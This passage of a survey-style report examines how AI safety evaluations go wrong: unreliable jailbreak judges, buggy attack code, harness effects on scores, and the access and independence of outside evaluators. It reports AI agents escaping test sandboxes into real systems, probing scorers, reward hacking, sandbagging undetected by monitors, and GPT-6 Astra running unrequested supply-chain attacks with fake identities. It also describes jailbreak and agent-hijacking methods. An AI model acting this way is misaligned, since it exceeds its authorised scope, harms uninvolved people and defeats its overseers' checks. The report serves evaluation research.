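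Chatbot Arena shows that secrecy about procedures can matter as much as secrecy about prompts. The public writes the prompts and casts the votes, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) still classes the site as a private evaluator because it hides part of the evaluation. Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the site for three months to find out how many private model versions companies were testing.

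MLCommons's remedy is to keep complete records and let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. So far, this has included a review of the attack code by one of its member organisations. A reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing, especially because the benchmark's developers include Google DeepMind employees and two of the eight systems are Google models. Such a reviewer could check that each attack works, have people regrade a sample of the answers, and try stronger attacks on the same requests.

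Even so, a few approved auditors will probably find fewer faults than an open community would. MLCommons could let more people look for faults by publishing each version's prompts once it has replaced them, as long as the old prompts are no longer dangerous. Jailbreaks that still work on open-weight models could stay dangerous for a long time, because people can keep using the old parameters after the developer has fixed the problem.

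## Audits of the instruments: judges, harness software and test environments

Outsiders cannot inspect the judge or the attack code that MLCommons asks them to trust. Audits of public judges and code suggest that much can go wrong with both.

AutoAttack avoids most of these problems because image classifiers are easy to test. Each image comes with a correct label, so a program can tell whether an attack worked by comparing that label with the classifier's output. It can check the limit on pixel changes by subtracting the original image from the altered one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language-model judges, notes that robustness can be assessed directly when the task is simple classification. A classifier also has no tools, so it needs no sandbox (an isolated environment in which a model can run commands) and cannot affect anything outside the test. Image evaluations therefore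 had fewer parts where mistakes could occur, though researchers still made some, as DEEPSEC's faulty attacks showed.

### Inside a harness

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for testing language models, published by a British government body. The UK AI Security Institute defines an evaluation in Inspect as a task that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair faulty software. The evaluation could work like this:

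1. Dataset: each sample has an input, such as a description of a fault, and a target, which is the ideal answer or guidance for grading.
2. Solver: this part gets an answer from the model. It can be a single request or an agent that uses tools over many turns. Here it would give the model instructions and a command line, then return the result of each command.
3. Sandbox: the model's commands run in a separate environment, so they should not affect the tester's own systems.
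4. Scorer: this part grades the result by comparing text, asking another model or running a custom check. Here it could run the repaired program's tests.
5. Log: the harness records the run so that people can examine it later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes an example of scanning these records for refusals and other problems.

Testers who use Inspect share components and a log format, which makes it easier to rerun and check one another's work. They still choose the samples, instructions, tools, number of attempts and grader, so two laboratories could both use Inspect and run very different tests. Because AutoAttack fixes nearly all of these choices, a reader can tell what the tester did from its name alone.

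Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, comes closer to a shared test. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains the collection, asks anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it (*inspect-evals 0.22.0*), so outsiders can help correct the tests.

Shared software has not yet led to a common safety test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and the results they report.

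### Judges that see jailbreaks in refusals

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a simple grading mistake. A model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and instead wrote a warning to parents about the danger. A judge that checks only for stock refusal phrases counts this as a successful jailbreak, because the warning contains none. Language-model judges can make a similar mistake. One counted an answer as harmful because it began with "Certainly" and stayed close to the subject of the request, although it gave only defensive advice.

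Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, who developed the trained attacker IHO, compared the automated judge StrongREJECT with human labels in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. The largest error was for an earlier attack on the Circuit Breakers defense, which StrongREJECT scored as successful on 36.7% of behaviors. One of the researchers read all 65 answers that the judge had flagged, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. By that researcher's labels, the attack had succeeded on only 11.7% of behaviors, so the judge's figure was 213% too high.

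That figure comes from one attack on one defense and from one person's labels, so it is not a typical error rate. Circuit Breakers is also unusually hard to grade, because it often makes a model answer harmful requests with incoherent text. Limbach and colleagues found that two versions of the Llama Guard filter gave such text high harmfulness scores. Another judge, AEGIS, counted empty answers as jailbreaks.

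Even a small judge error rate matters when an attack gets many attempts, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. The IHO experiments allowed 512 answers per behavior. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would produce a 40% attack success rate against a model that had never given a harmful answer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends reporting attacks with one attempt separately from attacks with many, and checking the successes by hand.

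The choice of judge and its threshold also affect how far one attack leads another. IHO's largest lead, 72% against 25% on Circuit Breakers, was measured with StrongREJECT, whose scores IHO had also been trained on. Under HarmBench's judge, the lead shrinks to 60% against 50%, a difference of four behaviors out of 40. Lowering StrongREJECT's threshold for a harmful answer from 0.8 to 0.5 raises both of its rates, and IHO still leads, 100% to 85%.

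A judge's errors would largely cancel out in comparisons if it made them equally often for every model and attack. Beyer and colleagues tested this by having two popular judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, grade about 5.27 million answers. The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models, even though the four models compared were all versions of Mistral 7B. A defense can therefore appear to improve safety just because it changes the model's style in a way that makes one judge grade answers wrongly. Limbach and colleagues cite *A Coin Flip for Safety* for the finding that standard judges can fall to near-random accuracy on answers produced by new attacks or models.

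### Re-grading with JailMeter

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight existing judges on the same answers. They ran 11 jailbreaks on 60 harmful questions against GPT-4o mini, removed the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model had understood the harmful request and answered it completely. The published percentages imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, met this standard. The table shows six of the eight judges and JailMeter, the paper's new judge.

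| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real successes it found | Share of its flagged answers that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 98.63% | 23.61% |
| PastTense | 69.39% | 75.34% | 39.86% |
| Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench, general model with a prompt | 79.70% | 80.82% | 52.68% |
| HarmBench, specially trained model | 80.30% | 84.93% | 53.45% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 25.71% | 69.23% |
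| JailMeter | 97.27% | 94.52% | 93.24% |

A judge that answered "no" every time would have classified 77.88% of these answers correctly, so an accuracy near 80% is weak evidence that a judge works. Five of the eight existing judges did no better than this baseline. JailbreakRadar's judge flagged about 305 of the 330 answers, so a researcher who relied on it would have reported a success rate of 92% instead of 22%. Llama Guard missed every success.

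JailMeter splits an answer into pieces and keeps those that relate to the original question. It then revises this selection several times, checking that the pieces are relevant and that nothing superfluous remains. A language model then decides whether the selected pieces answer the question. When Huang and colleagues used only this last step, accuracy was 87.88%, so selecting the pieces accounts for about nine points of JailMeter's accuracy.

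The comparison favours JailMeter because its developers defined success, labelled the answers by that definition and built a judge to apply it. Some of the other judges were built for different purposes, such as finding violations of a company's safety policy. JailMeter is designed to count an incomplete answer as a failed attack, even though such an answer can still be dangerous.

Huang and colleagues then used a smaller version of JailMeter to re-grade the 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Some attacks did much worse than their original papers had reported. These attacks had typically rewritten or broken up the harmful request until its meaning changed, and the model answered the changed request. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but often because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak, so a low success rate can reflect a model's lack of capability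 rather than good protection.

### The semantic reconstruction game

Davis and colleagues proposed a judge that starts from the answer instead of the request. A language model is given only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. If the answer contains nothing of substance, the attack has failed. Otherwise, a language model writes five decoys, similar requests for something slightly different. The judge then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and decides which is closer in substance to the original request, or that neither matches. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most comparisons.

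They ran four attacks on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using three small language models as judges. The middle columns of the table give the attack success rates when each judge simply answered whether the model had complied.

| Attack | Qwen 3.5 9B as judge | Ministral 3 8B as judge | Gemma 4 12B as judge | Range with the reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8% | 68% | 84% | 64–86% |
| PAP | 0% | 2% | 64% | 18–34% |
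| I-GCG | 6% | 10% | 88% | 36–48% |
| SlotGCG | 4% | 12% | 78% | 42–70% |

Each judge guided the I-GCG attack while it was running and also scored the answers, so changing the judge changed the attack too. The 82-point difference is therefore not a comparison of three judges on the same answers. The table still shows what three researchers could have published about one attack on one model if each had picked a different judge.

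The game reduces these differences, but it often misses real jailbreaks. Davis and colleagues calculate how far its result can be from the true success rate $\varphi$. Let $r$ be the rate the game measures, after correcting for errors in the comparisons. Let $\alpha$ be the largest share of harmful answers from which the request cannot be reconstructed, and $\beta$ the largest share of unsuccessful ones from which it can. Then

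$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta}\ \le\ \varphi\ \le\ \frac{r}{1-\alpha}.$$

The judges failed to recover the request from about 40% of substantive harmful answers. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.02$ and a measured rate of 42%, the true rate could be between 41% and 70%.

Davis and colleagues consider it an advantage that the game tends to miss jailbreaks rather than report false ones, because papers that propose attacks tend to overstate their success. But missed jailbreaks also make a model look safer than it is, so they warn against using the game alone to certify safety. Testers can find out which way a judge errs by having people grade a sample of both the answers it flagged and those it passed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for every new attack or defense.

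### Bugs in the attack code

A sound judge cannot correct for a badly programmed attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a toolbox of attacks and fixed several faults in earlier code, including some in how text is split into tokens. The gradient attack GCG, for example, tries to make a model begin its answer with a particular phrase. If the code places that phrase one space away from where the model would naturally start, the attack wastes much of its optimization on the space. Fixing such faults raised GCG's success rate against a Llama 2 model by up to 28%, with the requests and attack unchanged.

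Beyer and colleagues had reported the same 28% for a misplaced space, also using GCG on Llama 2. Tim Beyer worked on both papers, so this is probably one result reported twice.

Other bugs make an attack look stronger than it is. GCG works directly on tokens, but a real user can only type text, and some token sequences do not correspond to any text. Earlier programs checked the attacker's part of the prompt separately and missed cases in which its first or last characters merged with the text next to it. AdversariaLLM examined 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Its check rejected 2% more candidates than existing checks did, and the problem affected 94% of the runs.

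Faults can also affect the model being attacked. Testers often send a model many prompts at once to save time, which should not change its answers if it always picks the most likely next token. But with a standard implementation, Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched those it gave when prompts were sent one at a time in only 19% of cases. AdversariaLLM raised this to 71%.

Results can vary even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The first row of the table is their baseline, and each other row changes one setting.

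| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat format, strict filter for impossible prompts | 77% |
| Chat format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
| Characters outside basic English text allowed | 73% |
| Model's parameters stored less precisely to save memory | 71% |
| No system message (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) | 47% |

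A developer could make the model look 14 points safer by storing its parameters less precisely and using Meta's format instead of Hugging Face's. Many published differences between defenses are smaller than this.

### Errors at every stage

Beyer and colleagues trace errors through the whole evaluation, starting with the prompts. Jailbreak datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers use just 40 or 50 without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

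Researchers often give attacks different amounts of computation, which makes comparisons between them unfair. The attacks also tend to target the same fixed opening phrases for the model's response, such as "Sure, here". R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, held up fairly well against other attacks that used those phrases but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. R2D2 is another defense that overfit to the attacks used in its training.

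Testers also usually have the model pick the most likely token at every step, which can hide harmful answers that appear under the more random sampling that real chatbots use.

Beyer and colleagues also consider two arguments against their own position: small tests are cheap, which lets academic researchers try more ideas, and image generation improved quickly even though its standard measures were flawed. These arguments support using rough tests to find promising methods, because a large improvement will show up despite the noise. They are weaker support for using such tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, when a difference of ten points may matter.

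A shared toolbox can remove some of these errors. AdversariaLLM includes 12 attacks and records how much computation each one uses. It comes with a package of 13 judges, which warns users if their settings differ from those of the original study. But results can still vary between computers. The toolbox was also built mainly for open-weight models and did not support separate defenses added around a model, which many commercial systems rely on.

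### One model, two headline scores

The harness can change a result as much as a new model would. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published both results on the same day.

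The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Getting the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

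OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model works under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own software. Many people mistakenly compared the 99.9% score announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this.

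For a dangerous capability, the higher score would be the relevant one, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the software that makes it perform best. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured such a capability, a tester who used only the Standard harness would have underestimated Astra by at least 37 points.

Scoring rules can matter even more than memory. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an earlier METR report of models that exploited the test software, or test cases they could see, instead of doing the task. Counting such a run as a success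 credits the model with work it did not do, but a model scored as failing might have been able to do the work honestly, so its ability may be underestimated.

The tasks can also be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, and judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. A broken task may reject correct work or accept incorrect work, so readers cannot tell from a score of 70% how many of the sound tasks a model solved. Rerunning the same harness would not reveal the faults, because it would reproduce the same score each time.

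### Tests that reached real systems

In several cases in 2026, sandboxes failed to keep models' actions inside the test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

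Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. It attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. Unlike a fault in AutoAttack, which can produce a wrong number, a fault in a sandbox can harm people who have no connection with the test.

A model that reaches systems outside its sandbox can also invalidate the score, because it may find help there or learn how the scorer works, and pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to check the sandbox's isolation before a run and examine the logs afterwards, just as they check an attack's code or a judge's decisions. Even in a properly isolated test, models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they may behave differently in ordinary use.

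## Field record: outside evaluation of frontier models

Outside testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer decides when testing starts, how long it lasts and what the testers may see, and its agreement with them determines how much the public learns. RobustBench's maintainers had far more control, since they had a copy of each network, ran the test themselves and published every score.

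### Who tests, and with what access

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. By February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release, according to its own list of posts. Later that year, AISI and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories (Carrier Management, 2026), and OpenAI also describes its arrangements with both governments as voluntary.

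OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one result of this access. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. A fixed list of tests might well have recorded both faults as harmless, because finding the danger required people to study how this product worked.

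Private evaluators usually specialise. METR measures how much work models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio tests knowledge of biology, and Irregular tests hacking. Most of this work depends on the developers. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations and shows whether a developer took part in each. Of the six reports listed between April 2025 and September 2026, five were partnerships, and the other covers models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

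*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term "third-party" for independent testers and calls evaluators under contract to the developer "second-party". By that stricter definition, some of the best-known outside evaluations are second-party.

Outside evaluators are often short of time as well. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If evaluators find no dangerous ability in four days, that is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one than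 if they had searched for 20.

| Step | RobustBench | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Maintainers hold the trained network | Developer gives access to unreleased models, under agreed terms |
| Test | The same AutoAttack for every entry | Each evaluator runs its own tests |
| Time | As long as the attacks take | Often under two weeks before release |
| Publication | Every entry on one public board | Depends on the agreement |
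| Later attacks | Anyone can submit one, and the ranking changes | Outsiders can attack the released product, if its terms allow it |
| After a bad result | The entry drops in the ranking | The developer decides what to do |

Open-weight models come closest to RobustBench's arrangement because evaluators can download them without permission. AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

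### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into without help. Experts build the ranges and, in most of them, plant a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. A later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May.

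By December, AISI had also published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy. The table's Clopper-Pearson intervals show which success rates are compatible with the results of so few runs.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
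| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The two Mythos results don't show that the newer checkpoint was better, because two equally able versions would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. But even three successes prove that the model could carry out the whole attack under these conditions, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

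AISI acknowledged that its ranges at the time, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This made The Last Ones an easier target, so a success there is evidence about undefended networks.

Zero Energy addresses part of this objection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on the machines. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody planted an attack route in it. The agent started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

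Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the cybersecurity range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router in the range also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's statement that the agents began "from a position of assumed compromise". The 23 successes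 therefore show that these models could take over a well-protected network once they had a way in, but not that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points are fair. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it could be easier or harder to attack than a particular company's.

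OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had been on the market for about two weeks when AISI published its result on 1 December.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the Astra models' successes. AISI has found that giving agents more computation changes what they can do in its tests, and it says better software or a human guide could also improve the Zero Energy results. Sol's score of zero may therefore partly reflect the compute budget. A range also loses most of its value as a measurement once a model solves it every time. AutoAttack still distinguishes the best CIFAR-10 networks after six years, but Zero Energy can now distinguish the two Astra models only by time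 and cost.

Other evaluators also found a large improvement from Sol to Astra on their own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect how hard the challenges are for models. The agreement between AISI and Irregular is still useful, because two different tests are unlikely to share faults.

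### An attack that nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions. AISI had the model run a security test against a defined list of targets, inside a simulation with no connection to real systems. It had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. AISI counted how often the model attacked targets outside the list through a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people use).

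Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had reason to look for this behaviour because agents in one of its earlier tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

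The instructions may explain part of the 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. But Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and unclear wording can't explain those attacks.

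The comparison between models doesn't separate willingness to attack from ability. A model that tries to attack but lacks the skill to finish counts the same as one that never tries, so some of Astra's lead over Sol may come from greater skill. But AISI says Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might attack more freely if it treats the environment as unreal, or behave better if it treats it as a test.

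OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be correct, because a model can behave better across ordinary tasks and worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's figure better reflects typical use, but it conceals the failure AISI found, the same problem seen in DEEPSEC's averages.

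AISI's result supports the claim that this version of Astra, without its classifiers, will sometimes carry out a serious attack that nobody requested. The 29.2% rate comes from one scenario, which AISI designed with earlier incidents in mind, so it doesn't mean that the same share of customers' security tests would end this way. AISI says only that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

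Readers could easily have missed the finding when OpenAI launched the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card described independent evaluations with simulated supply-chain attacks, but the launch announcement left them out. AISI published its own post on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. RobustBench, by contrast, always shows the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack score.

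### Do developers act on the findings?

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings, classified them, and searched for public evidence of a response.

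| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, without a specific and proportionate documented response | 154 (86.0%) |
| Of the 211, with documented uptake in policy | 40 |
| Of those 40, with binding action | 1 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it revealed a possible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks, which makes it harder for companies to object that the researchers invented the standard. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly credited the finding.

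That is a demanding definition. A finding would count among the 154 even if the developer quietly fixed the fault, or announced a new safeguard without saying who had prompted it, so the 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The 14% is a lower limit on how often companies respond, and the true rate could be well above it. Companies had also had little time to respond to the latest findings, and deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement. Casper has argued publicly for stronger outside evaluation, so he isn't neutral, though the counts can be checked against public documents.

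Even with these limits, the result matters to anyone who relies on outside evaluation, because a customer or regulator who reads about a serious fault usually can't find out whether the developer has fixed it. After CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI described the faults publicly and named who had found them.

The study can't capture influence that a developer doesn't acknowledge, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to AISI's concern, raised about GPT-6 Astra, that safeguards might not be enough for later models. AISI's findings may have influenced OpenAI,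 but the reported reason was the internal tests. Under the Belfer definition, shelving the model would not count as a response to AISI unless OpenAI said it was one.

The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a lot because of a safety test, and that its own tests can matter more than anyone else's. There is also a gap in outside testing, since people who evaluate only released models would never have seen GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI's staff could already have been working with it.

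### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a developer, could close that gap. They could examine models during training and internal use, investigate incidents and check whether the company follows its own rules. The heads of several leading AI companies called for such arrangements in September 2026. In the middle of that month, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply evaluators who would have employee-like access, which NPR calls the field's first partnership of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) refers to an earlier embedded assessment at Anthropic, whose findings METR used in its Frontier Risk Report.

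Developers had already made a general case for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outsiders can confirm safety claims, use independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. The report recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly presents them as additional evidence for a developer's claims.

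Embedding evaluators in the company is easier to justify now that models are harder to judge from their answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. An outsider who sees only the answers has even less chance of noticing. Someone inside the company could compare the test results with training records and the model's behaviour in everyday internal work. This would not solve the problem completely, since OpenAI also reports that the model's written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring.

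Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to produce good evidence, but that access alone doesn't produce it. The announcements tend to blur this distinction. SecureBio, for example, had access to Astra, but four days were too few for the assessment it had planned. Aswad (2026) raises the same doubt in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asking whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

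### The dispute over independence

Anyone with a copy of a network and AutoAttack's code could repeat the RobustBench test, so it hardly mattered who maintained the benchmark. When a model is unreleased, readers have to trust whoever evaluated it, because few people can repeat the evaluation.

On 18 September 2026, the industry group AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what would justify that trust. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Florian Tramèr, whose team broke the thirteen image defenses. The letter sets five conditions:

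1. **Independence.** The company must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies should embed more than one organisation and let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for limited redactions, for a limited time.
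4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not face lawsuits or lose its funding because its findings are unflattering.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Accenture's role at Anthropic seems to conflict with the first condition. NPR reports that another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. This relationship gives Accenture's evaluators a reason to be lenient, though it doesn't show that they will be, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

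METR comes closer to meeting the conditions but still has the problem. It takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and says it controls its own research methods. It has disclosed that free access and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

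Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These critics suspect ideological bias, while critics of Accenture's role worry about commercial bias. The letter's second condition partly addresses both concerns. Evaluators with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes, and readers could use disagreements between them to see where the evidence is weak.

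Publication terms may matter more than personal ties. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* regards this as a good example, but notes that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Other agreements have an exit clause, which lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. The paper concedes that such clauses may encourage companies to take part. But if developers can withhold bad reports, the published ones will make the models look better than they are, much as selective publication could raise scores on Chatbot Arena.

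### Who pays

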